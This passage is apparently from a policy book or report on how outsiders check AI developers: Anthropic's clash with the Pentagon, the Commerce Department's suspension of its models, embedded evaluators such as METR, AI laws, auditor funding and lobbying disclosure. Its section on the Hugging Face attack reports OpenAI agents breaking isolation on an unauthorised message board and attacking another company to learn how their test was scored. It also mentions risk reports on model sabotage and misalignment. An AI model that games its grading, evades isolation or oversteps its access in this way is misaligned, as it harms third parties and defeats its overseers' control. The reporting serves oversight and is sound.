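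The majority had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but said the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges were treating the company much as Pettit thinks people should treat a kind master (see "The objection that such trust puts decisive power in a few hands"). A general who depends on a supplier's continued good judgement is at that supplier's mercy, even if the judgement has always been good. But Anthropic had stated its limits openly in its terms, and the Pentagon could have bought another model. The law's obvious targets are suppliers who conceal something, so Henderson's reading seems to me the better one.

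### OpenAI's agreement, and what Anthropic already sold

Hours after Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI said it had reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. Altman said the company shared Anthropic's concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons. But OpenAI accepted the phrase about all lawful purposes and tied its limits largely to existing law and Pentagon policy. As further safeguards, it would run its models only on cloud servers, keep its own filters in place, and have its engineers work alongside the military.

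Critics replied that existing law allows a lot, including buying Americans' location records from data brokers without a warrant. Within days OpenAI negotiated extra wording against deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data, and Altman admitted that the original announcement had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

The two companies wanted to forbid similar things but disagreed about who should make the final decision. If the government changed its policy on autonomous weapons, the limits in a contract tied to that policy might change too, but Anthropic's would not. OpenAI's practical controls may still be more effective than a clause that no outsider can monitor, because an engineer who can see how the military uses a model may notice a breach.

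Anthropic's limits were also narrow. They protected people in the United States from mass surveillance, but not foreigners abroad, and Amodei said that he supported lawful foreign intelligence work. He also didn't object to fully autonomous weapons in principle, but he thought current models were too unreliable for them and had offered to help the Pentagon with research to make them more reliable. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that American forces had used Claude, through Palantir, in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and again in strikes on Iran shortly after Trump's order to stop using it. Claude could have been used in both operations without breaking either of Anthropic's two rules.

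People who think a careful developer shouldn't help wage war at all can object that the dispute was over only the last few per cent of the military's requests. That is a reasonable criticism of the company's image, but it's less damaging to the refusal itself. Anthropic risked much more than a $200 million contract by refusing, because many of its business customers also work for the Pentagon. However, the publicity helped the company, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's American chart of free apps that weekend.

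### The order to switch off Fable 5

The second confrontation came in June, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone, presumably because it had no quick way to check its customers' nationality.

This is the only known case of anyone stopping an Anthropic release that its chief executive wanted, and the government did it, rather than a director or trustee. The government had a finished product withdrawn within days of its launch, while the four directors in the hypothetical example above would have struggled to act within a week.

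The government's objections in the two disputes were also opposite. In February it punished Anthropic for restricting Claude too much, and in June it suspended Claude because people could get round its restrictions. Different departments were responsible, and each could have had a good argument. Even a company that tried to satisfy both would have struggled to work out what the government wanted, and no law specified it.

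The June order shows that a state can quickly stop a release it thinks is dangerous. But to judge whether the order was sensible, the public would need to know what officials had found, how serious the weakness was, and whether other models shared it.

### Whether a state can tolerate the refusal

Ben Thompson defended the Pentagon's side, or at least predicted that it would win, in *Anthropic and Alignment*, published in March. He took seriously Amodei's comparison of advanced AI chips to nuclear weapons, and asked what the United States would do if a private company had built nuclear weapons and wanted to set conditions on their use. He answered that no state would allow it. He argued that laws ultimately depend on someone with the power to enforce them, so a government that let a company acquire comparable power would risk its own authority. In his view, Anthropic could either accept a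 subordinate position or expect the government to try to destroy it.

He also argued that this was right on democratic grounds, because voters can remove a president but not Amodei. If surveillance laws are out of date, as many people believe, Congress should change them, not an executive in San Francisco through a contract.

The argument's prediction has been fairly accurate, since the government did try to punish Anthropic and one court has let it. But the comparison with nuclear weapons works only if the company controls something that the state can't get elsewhere. The Pentagon signed with OpenAI on the same day that it expelled Anthropic, so Anthropic's refusal to supply what the military wanted did not give it command of the military.

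Thompson would have a much stronger case if Anthropic became the only supplier of the best models. Its refusal would then determine what the military could do, and a handful of founders would be making defence policy.

The reply to Thompson's democratic argument is that governments also need people who can refuse them. An elected president may want to do something illegal, or something that is legal only because nobody foresaw it, and in the past he needed many people to help. Suppose a programme of mass surveillance requires 500 analysts, and each has a 1 per cent chance of refusing or going to the press. The chance that none of them does is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent. If AI does most of the work and only five people are needed, that chance rises to about 95 per cent. Real analysts influence one another, and an agency can sometimes replace those who refuse, but AI still reduces the number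 of people who could object. A supplier that refuses to let its model do the job adds back one party that can object.

One refusal doesn't achieve much if a rival is willing, as OpenAI was on most points. A refusal by all five developers would achieve more, but it would also look much more like the private veto that Thompson fears. So refusal protects citizens best when it gives companies the most power over a government. Anyone who approves of Anthropic's stand should ask whether they would still approve if xAI used the same power to refuse a government they had voted for.

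### Giving nobody the last word

If neither executives nor an unchecked government should decide alone, one alternative is to require both to agree. Suppose each would wrongly approve 10 per cent of harmful uses and wrongly refuse 10 per cent of good ones. If their mistakes are independent, both would approve only 1 per cent of harmful uses, but together they would block 19 per cent of good ones. That might be worthwhile for autonomous weapons but too restrictive for software that schedules lorries, so the requirement makes sense only for uses where a mistake would be very serious.

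The benefit also disappears if either side can frighten the other into agreeing. A developer that expects to be blacklisted will approve whatever the Pentagon approves. Lin's judgment therefore matters even to people who dislike Anthropic's terms, because a company's refusal is worth something only if the government can't punish it for speaking up. The government can reasonably buy from another company, but it needs a much better reason to tell thousands of contractors to do the same.

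Developers should have duties in return. A supplier that sets limits on a model should state them in the contract, as Anthropic did, and shouldn't secretly change the model once soldiers rely on it. While Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court, it introduced hidden limits on Fable 5's help with AI research, which can't have reassured the generals. Congress could pass a law on the surveillance of Americans that applied to every developer and agency, so that nobody had to depend on the terms of one company's contract.

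The June order and Anthropic's October draft bill take nearly opposite approaches to emergencies. In June, officials stopped a model first and left the argument for later. Under the draft bill, they would have had to convince a judge beforehand that a catastrophe was imminent. Temporary restraining orders fall between the two. American courts can issue one without hearing the other side, but an order issued this way normally expires after 14 days unless a judge extends it. An agency could likewise suspend a model at once and give its reasons, but lose that power within two weeks unless it persuaded a court. The judge would then need evidence about the model from someone working for neither the agency nor the developer (see "Checking safety claims from outside").

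## Checking safety claims from outside

A court deciding whether a suspended model should stay switched off would hear from the agency that it was dangerous and from the developer that it was safe. To choose between them, the judge would need what anyone needs to check a developer's claims:

- *A stated standard.* Nobody can refute "our models are safe". "This model gives an amateur no significant help in making a virus, as measured by this test" could turn out to be false.
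- *Access to the evidence.* Someone outside the company has to see the test results, the logs or the model itself.
- *An assessor who doesn't depend on the company*, whether for money, future work or goodwill.
- *Publication* of the findings, including what the assessor couldn't see.
- *A consequence* if the claim is false.

A weakness in one of these conditions can make the check ineffective even if the others are strong. Suppose a developer makes a false claim. There is an 80 per cent chance that the evidence is somewhere the assessor can look, a 70 per cent chance that she recognises it, a 90 per cent chance that she is willing to report it, and a 90 per cent chance that the public can read her report. The chance of exposure is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 45 per cent. If the company's lawyers have to approve the report and would let a damaging finding through only 30 per cent of the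 time, the last 90 per cent becomes 30 per cent, and the chance of exposure falls to about 15 per cent. If exposure wouldn't harm the company, even the certainty of it won't deter false claims.

A published safety framework only sets the standard a company should meet. Anthropic's risk reports add evidence, but the company decides what goes in them. The August report covered Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2, and raised the company's rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*. A company that only wanted to look good would have been less likely to raise that rating. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists a review by Claude of the misalignment assessment, but Claude is not an independent assessor of itself. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic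 Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the report but had not done so.

### METR's reviews

Most of the outside review of Anthropic so far has come from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that studies what AI systems can do on their own. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. In May, METR (2026) found that another Anthropic report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. Anthropic revised both reports, and METR reviewed the revisions. Outside review is useful even when nobody has lied, because people who have worked on an argument for months are bad at noticing its gaps.

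METR published two reviews of the August report in the autumn. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but did neither. Mowshowitz summarised the review as questioning the methodology while affirming that the risk was low. Although a reviewer who sees only the report can find bad arguments in it, she can't find a worrying test result that the company left out.

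The other review had much better access. Over about 11 weeks, METR studied internal data and interviewed staff to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. These findings are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger, but a developer that misses its own warning has less time to prepare.

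METR published a broader assessment of the acceleration on the same day. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Its evidence included three unreleased models that Anthropic had trained since the summer, which outsiders could not have tested by buying access to Claude.

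Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR said in its formal review only that crossing the early-warning threshold was plausible. If well-informed readers can't agree on whether a company has crossed a threshold, the threshold is not clear enough.

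Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it was protecting information that could help other developers go faster (METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but thought publishing the causes of the speed-up in Anthropic's AI R&D would give rivals a roadmap (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). Helping rivals go faster is a real danger, and avoiding it is also good for Anthropic's business. METR was able to list the kinds of evidence it left out. Readers who trust METR therefore learned something important about Anthropic, but other researchers couldn't repeat the analysis.

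Nobody could penalise Anthropic for what METR found. In the same statement, McCandlish promised new steps on safety and security, and Anthropic announced its pause 25 days later. Outsiders can't tell whether the review prompted the pause. If it did, publishing the findings was enough to make Anthropic act in this case, even without a penalty.

### Embedded evaluators

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested particular models on terms the developer set. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic, the developer with the best safety reputation, the highest overall grade, but it ranked OpenAI first on risk assessment, partly because OpenAI worked with a wider range of outside testers.

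On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised to bring in embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing access similar to an employee's. Altman promised the same for OpenAI. A month later, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what such reviewers could publish. Within days, on 15 October, Anthropic announced more generous terms. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees now have desks and computers at Anthropic and see roughly what the company's own risk assessors see. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that the six can't share what they see even with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

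Anthropic gives outside evaluators three levels of access. METR has the highest, and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has the lowest. Evaluators at the middle level see less than METR does but, like METR, can publish without approval.

Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* examines the agreements OpenAI signed with four groups on 16 November. Apollo Research is looking for signs that models might secretly work against their developers. Transluce is assessing the quality of OpenAI's own tests. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, so its role is closer to a contractor's.

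| | What the assessor sees | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Most internal systems, but not customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Its findings, without a veto; Anthropic can cut narrowly defined kinds of information |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons | What Anthropic approves |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers, for four months | Two reports; OpenAI can cut confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
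| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, alignment tests and their results, for six weeks | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Anthropic has come much closer to keeping its promise. OpenAI's assessors work in short pilots, can't read internal Slack messages, and can talk only to selected staff. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. This protects OpenAI from published gossip, but it also lets the company delay a true story by not responding. Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI has refused.

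All four are studying OpenAI's models and tests. None is checking whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is the most important omission for anyone trying to judge whether it keeps its word. A model could pass all of these examinations even if the company ignored its own framework, and following the framework perfectly would not guarantee a safe model.

Judging by the public evidence, the other developers are further behind. Google, Meta and xAI's parent company have accepted outside evaluation in principle. But METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists model evaluations going back to March 2023, and none are of models from those three companies. The listed models are from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Qwen.

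Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, though it concedes the parallel is imperfect. Banks must admit their examiners by law, and the regulator can order a bank to change its practices, whereas METR's team is at Anthropic by invitation and can't order anything. Even examiners with legal powers can become too deferential. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to investigate its failures. He reported in 2009 that its staff had been reluctant to speak up and had deferred too much to the banks they supervised.

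### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded four days later that its agents had probably carried it out. The first public account came from the victim, which could examine its own systems without anyone's permission.

On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, published investigations. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR also concluded that they seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

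OpenAI could describe which systems its agents had entered, but the public would have had obvious reason to doubt its explanation of why they did it. METR gave the public a second opinion on the agents' reasons, which affect what OpenAI should fix. If agents break in to steal answers, a developer can store the answers somewhere safer, but that won't help much if they will attack another company to learn how they are being graded. The finding about the message board also shows that someone has to test whether a developer's agents are isolated, because the developer's word isn't enough.

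A study of one incident can't show how often smaller ones happen, or whether managers ignored earlier warnings. OpenAI also held the agents' records, so METR needed OpenAI's cooperation to read them. METR's *Featured Research* lists the investigation as a partnership. METR has since proposed surveying a developer's internal incidents more broadly and checking whether training might be hiding evidence of worse behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its November announcement that the agreed scope is narrower than METR's proposal.

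Future investigators may also get less help from the staff. In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers who, according to Mowshowitz, had been closely involved with METR's report. Two of them believe they lost their jobs over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information, and it disputes their account. Outsiders can't tell who is right. But one of the three said former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties, and if that is true, evaluators will learn less from interviews whatever the reason for the dismissals. (Legal protection for whistleblowers belongs to "Checking political and commercial conduct".)

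METR is now investigating Anthropic's own hacking incidents. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, its staff came across a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Anthropic might never have noticed the fourth incident if no outsider had asked for the transcripts.

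Those numbers also show why assessors need broad access. If each of the four incidents had appeared in only one transcript, a random sample of a million transcripts would have had less than a 1 per cent chance of including any of them. An assessor would need to search the whole collection or know where to look.

### How much assurance an audit gives

When an evaluator says that a developer's claim is sound, readers need to know how thoroughly the evaluator checked it. In January 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute proposed four "AI Assurance Levels". They range from a time-limited audit that relies heavily on what the company provides to continuous checking that should hold up even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. METR's October review would rank very low on a scale like this because it relied on one document, while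 METR's work inside Anthropic would rank considerably higher.

Such levels would make it harder for a company to advertise a quick look as a thorough audit. They would also let legislators ask for more assurance as models become more dangerous. A top-level audit would be slow and expensive, and would expose the developer's secrets to many people, so it would be wasted on a model that can do little harm.

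Even with full access, outside auditors are limited by the weak science of testing. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make test results informative about settings other than those tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that assessing systems that act on their own, or in groups, is harder still. These problems limit what an auditor can say about how a model will behave next year, but they matter much less for checking whether a company ran the tests it had promised, kept the results, and delayed the release when the results were bad. Auditors in other industries have long done similar checks, which bear most directly on whether a company keeps its word.

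### What the law requires

Everything described so far depends on the developers' consent. Several laws now make some checking compulsory:

| | Who checks | What they see | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state's emergency services office receives reports; the attorney general enforces | Published frameworks and model reports, serious incidents, and summaries of risks from internal use | $1 million per violation |
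| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; the attorney general enforces | Published frameworks, and serious incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| The EU's AI Act | The European Commission's AI Office, which can appoint outside experts | Documents, and the model itself, including its source code | 3 per cent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

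SB 53 sets a standard, requires developers to publish some information, and imposes a small penalty for violations, including materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But it doesn't require anyone outside the company to examine a model. A developer only has to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, and it can report that they weren't involved at all. The attorney general would therefore usually need an incident or an informant to learn that a report was false.

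The EU's powers are much stronger. Officials can demand access to the most powerful models and order a company to restrict or withdraw one. If a company with $50 billion in revenue had a one in five chance of being caught lying, the largest European fine, $1.5 billion, would be enough to deter a lie worth up to $300 million. The penalty for one SB 53 violation would deter a lie worth only $200,000. But the Commission couldn't enforce the EU rules until August 2026, so it has hardly any record of using them, and its fines will deter very little if companies don't expect officials to impose them.

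American states have also considered making audits compulsory or more reliable. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028, which California's SB 53 does not require. But Anthropic trained three new models between July and October 2026, so an annual audit could easily arrive after the developer had replaced the model it examined. Annual audits would be better suited to checking a company's procedures, which change more slowly.

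California's AB 1405 would have AI auditors register with the state and let the public report their misconduct, but it wouldn't require developers to hire an auditor. Another California bill, SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have had the attorney general approve private bodies to certify developers. Certification would have given a developer a defence against lawsuits over injury or property damage.

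SB 813 would have rewarded developers for passing instead of punishing them for failing. This could have attracted companies that would never otherwise volunteer for an audit. But developers could have chosen the most lenient certifier, and an injured person would have lost part of her remedy because of a check she had no say in.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 requires less than any of these. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (which now includes xAI) pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary, so breaking it carries no penalty. CNBC reported that it was still unclear who would fund the evaluators, how much they would see, and who they would report to.

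OpenAI has since presented its four November agreements as meeting its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible but thinks the agreements fall well short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. The accord's promise to work with an evaluator is easy to keep because it doesn't mention what the evaluator can see. The accord may still do some good, because it commits companies that had offered no embedded evaluators of their own. American law also forbids companies to deceive consumers, so a developer that falsely claimed to have passed an independent audit could face action by the Federal Trade Commission, which has already opened an inquiry into the industry.

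### Who pays the auditor

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold bundles of mortgages paid rating agencies to grade them, and could take their business elsewhere if they disliked the grade. The official American inquiry into the crisis found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. Moody's poor mathematical models also contributed to the inflated ratings, but an agency that had corrected its models before its competitors did would have lost customers.

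Aircraft certification failed in another way. The US Federal Aviation Administration lets manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, congressional investigators reported that 39 per cent of the Boeing employees who answered an internal survey about this role had perceived potential undue pressure. Amodei wants governments to regulate powerful models as they regulate aircraft, so it matters whether AI companies' own employees would do the checking.

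Embedded evaluators reverse the aviation arrangement by putting outsiders in the company, but somebody still has to pay them. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*, a 2025 statement, argued that outside assessment protects against blind spots. According to the marketing firm Stan Ventures, OpenAI said it compensates assessors with money or subsidised computing, and that payment never depends on the results. This rules out paying for a favourable result, but it doesn't remove an assessor's fear that the company won't hire her again after a harsh report.

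Anthropic has said its evaluators should have no shares in the company and no financial or operational dependence on it. By that standard, Accenture, the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named, is an odd choice. Anthropic will pay for its work. The two companies have also run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture is so large that Anthropic's fees probably matter little to it, but it helps to sell Claude, so it has an obvious reason not to announce that Claude is dangerous.

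METR is in a better position. It relies on donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it access to models and free use of them, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* explains. It still needs the companies' goodwill, because only a handful of developers build frontier models and METR would have little left to evaluate if two of them stopped giving it access. Anthropic can't veto METR's report, but it has no legal obligation to invite METR back.

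The Center for AI Safety overlooks Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, and the British taxpayers who fund the UK's AI Security Institute when it claims that Anthropic's leaders are roughly the only funders of AI safety work. But the other private money is less independent of Anthropic than it looks. Open Philanthropy's main backer, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic, and Jaan Tallinn, another of the field's largest donors, led the company's first major funding round.

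METR criticised Anthropic's reasoning in May and suggested in November, two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, that the company had missed its own warning. A captured reviewer probably wouldn't have done this, which is a good defence of METR. But it isn't evidence about organisations that have kept quiet, since nobody can count the reports they decided not to write. Wealthy donors can care more about safety than about their shares, and their donations may have paid for useful criticism, but legislators shouldn't have to rely on that when they could fund the checking another way.

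The best evidence on how to check safety claims from outside comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan described the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Normally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were above it. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors by lottery, paid them from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Later they also paid the auditors a bonus for accuracy. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then cut their pollution.

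The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which mattered most. Gujarat had many firms that could measure chimney smoke, but very few groups can assess a frontier model, so choosing assessors at random wouldn't achieve much. A government could still charge every large developer a fee, pay the assessors from the proceeds, and have a second team repeat part of their work. Anthropic's June framework raised the idea of assigning assessors at random, but its October bill left it out.

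## Checking political and commercial conduct

A safety audit covers models and the procedures for testing them. An assessor chosen by lottery and paid from a public fund could confirm that Anthropic had run every test it promised without learning what its lobbyists had told a senator. Other people check how a company lobbies, competes and treats its customers, mostly under laws older than the AI industry, and some of them can see much more than others.

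### What lobbying filings leave out

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires companies with lobbyists in Washington to file quarterly reports. Each report lists the approximate amount spent, the subjects and bills discussed, the people who did the lobbying, and the agencies or houses of Congress they contacted. Companies don't have to name the legislators they met, say which side they took, or attach any text they handed over. An executive who spends less than a fifth of her working time on lobbying usually doesn't count as a lobbyist, so she can visit senators without being named in the report.

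The filings don't include the companies' positions, which makes them much less useful than they look. Axios reports that Anthropic, Nvidia and AMD all lobbied on export controls in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic wants strict limits on selling advanced chips to China and Nvidia wants to sell them, but the filings alone wouldn't show that the two disagree. A filing could also disclose that Anthropic had discussed AI legislation in the autumn, but not that its draft bill would override state laws.

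American law already requires more disclosure from lobbyists for foreign governments. Under the Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938, they must give the Justice Department copies of material they circulate to two or more people. If lobbyists for a foreign ministry had sent the same draft bill to several congressional offices, they would probably have had to file it within 48 hours.

California makes companies list the bills they lobbied on, and its legislative committee reports name the organisations that formally supported or opposed each bill. Anyone can therefore confirm that Anthropic endorsed SB 53, but not what its staff said about the bill's wording in meetings. Massachusetts and Iowa make lobbyists declare whether they are for or against a bill, so such a rule is evidently workable.

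In the European Union, lobbyists must join a public register before meeting commissioners or senior officials, and the Commission publishes a list of those meetings. People can also request documents that companies sent to officials. In 2023, *Time* used documents obtained this way to show that OpenAI had argued that GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, was not in itself a high-risk system. At the time, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was touring the world calling for AI regulation. A company can sincerely favour regulation and still oppose one classification, but Europeans could judge OpenAI's sincerity only because they could read what it had told officials. Americans can make similar requests to federal agencies, but not to Congress.

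Election money can be even harder to trace. Super PACs must name their donors, but a non-profit that campaigns on policy generally doesn't have to, except for those who gave towards its election advertising. If it passes money to a super PAC, voters may see only the non-profit's name. Its tax return shows its total spending, but it can wait until November 2027, a year after the midterms, to file the return that covers January 2026. Anthropic announced its first gift to Public First Action, but if the donor had preferred to stay anonymous, the public might never have learned of the gift.

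### Publishing drafts and scoring positions

Congress could close much of this gap by requiring companies to publish the draft bills and position letters they send to legislators. Some confidentiality is useful because a legislator's office may want frank technical advice before it commits to a position, but delaying publication by a month would allow for that.

A developer could also publish its drafts voluntarily. Outsiders couldn't be sure that it had published everything, but leaving out an embarrassing letter would be risky. If ten people outside the company had a copy, and each independently had a 10 per cent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent.

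Somebody would then have to compare the letters with what the company says in public. InfluenceMap, a think tank in London, has done this for climate policy for about a decade. Its analysts collect evidence from the press and from companies' websites, responses to government consultations and reports to investors. They score each item from −2 to +2 for whether it obstructs or supports policies in line with climate science. They combine the scores into a grade from A+ to F, adjust it for the lobbying of the company's trade associations, and report separately how intensively the company lobbies. In 2023 they examined 293 of the world's largest companies that had set net-zero or similar targets, and judged 58 per cent to be at risk of "net zero greenwash" because their lobbying didn't match their targets.

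InfluenceMap can compare a company's position with the findings of the UN's climate panel. AI policy has no comparable consensus, so analysts would have to score each developer against its own stated policy. These scores would measure consistency rather than merit, so a company that openly opposed all regulation would score very well. But legislators need to know how consistent a company is when they decide whether to believe its public statements. Anthropic's draft bill would have scored badly against the company's own June framework.

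Averages could also hide the most important position. Suppose positions are scored from −2 to +2, and a developer supports nine minor disclosure rules (+2 each) but works to defeat the one bill that would let officials stop it (−2). Its average is 1.6, which converts to 90 on a scale from 0 to 100. A useful score would have to give more weight to rules that could really constrain the company, and be published with the evidence for each item.

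### Competition and consumer law

Regulators can see more of a company's commercial conduct because they can demand its private documents. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Anthropic and OpenAI, and the cloud companies investing in them (Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft), to hand over their investment agreements and details of who had a say in governance and new products. A year later its staff reported that some of the deals gave the cloud companies consultation and control rights, and committed the developers to spending much of the money on their investors' computing services.

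But competition law permits much of the conduct people complain about. American courts rarely force a company to supply a competitor, so OpenAI and Anthropic probably broke no law by cutting off Cursor and Windsurf. The courts also exempt lobbying. In the 1950s a group of railways ran a deceptive publicity campaign for laws that would hurt lorry companies, and presented some of it as the work of independent groups. The Supreme Court ruled in 1961 that this didn't violate competition law, because the railways were trying to influence legislation. If Anthropic were pursuing regulatory capture, competition law would do very little to stop it.

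The law may also hinder joint safety measures. In September 2026 four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that they had illegally agreed to slow down. Huamani (2026) explains in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the subscribers object to the leading rivals agreeing to slow down together, because customers would then get less for their money, but not to a company slowing down on its own. Much of their evidence consists of public statements made on the day Amodei called for a slower pace in an essay, but executives who applaud the same essay haven't necessarily agreed to anything.

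Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering safety conversations. Altman replied that the companies needn't wait for one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). In November a judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from what appears to be the same case (Mathur-Ashton, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, 2026). Amodei's request seems reasonable to me, as long as officials can read what the companies say to one another. Otherwise the companies could use a conversation about safety to agree on prices.

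*FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reports that the FTC's 2026 inquiry into AI developers concerns consumers, and that the agency hasn't said whether it has found any violation. In October, the FTC subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It wants documents about security incidents and safeguards, and some of the companies' marketing materials, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. With these records, officials can compare what a company told its customers with what its staff knew at the time, which journalists and evaluators can't easily do.

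Consumer law covers unfair practices as well as deceptive claims. Florida sued OpenAI in June for allegedly misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe. It also wants the court to declare the marketing and sale of ChatGPT in the state a public nuisance, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. In September the state asked the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and eight other states sued the company in October. A developer that advertises its carefulness gives officials more claims to test than one that never mentions safety, so Anthropic's reputation exposes it to deception charges that a less admired company can avoid by keeping quiet.

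Officials can also abuse these powers. Anthropic told investors that its political positions might lead to investigations, selective enforcement and unfavourable decisions on its employees' visas, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*. The warning is more than boilerplate, given the company's fight with the Pentagon. The FTC is investigating OpenAI as well, which makes retaliation a less likely motive in this case, but the FTC's chairman also sits on the White House's AI task force. The states provide some protection because no single politician controls all their attorneys general.

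### What the stock-market listing adds

Anthropic now has to be much more careful about what it tells investors. Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company is liable if its registration statement, including the prospectus, contains a false statement that matters to investors or omits a fact they need to avoid being misled. Buyers don't have to prove the company meant to deceive them. They can recover up to the difference between the offer price and the shares' later value, unless the company shows something else caused the drop in value.

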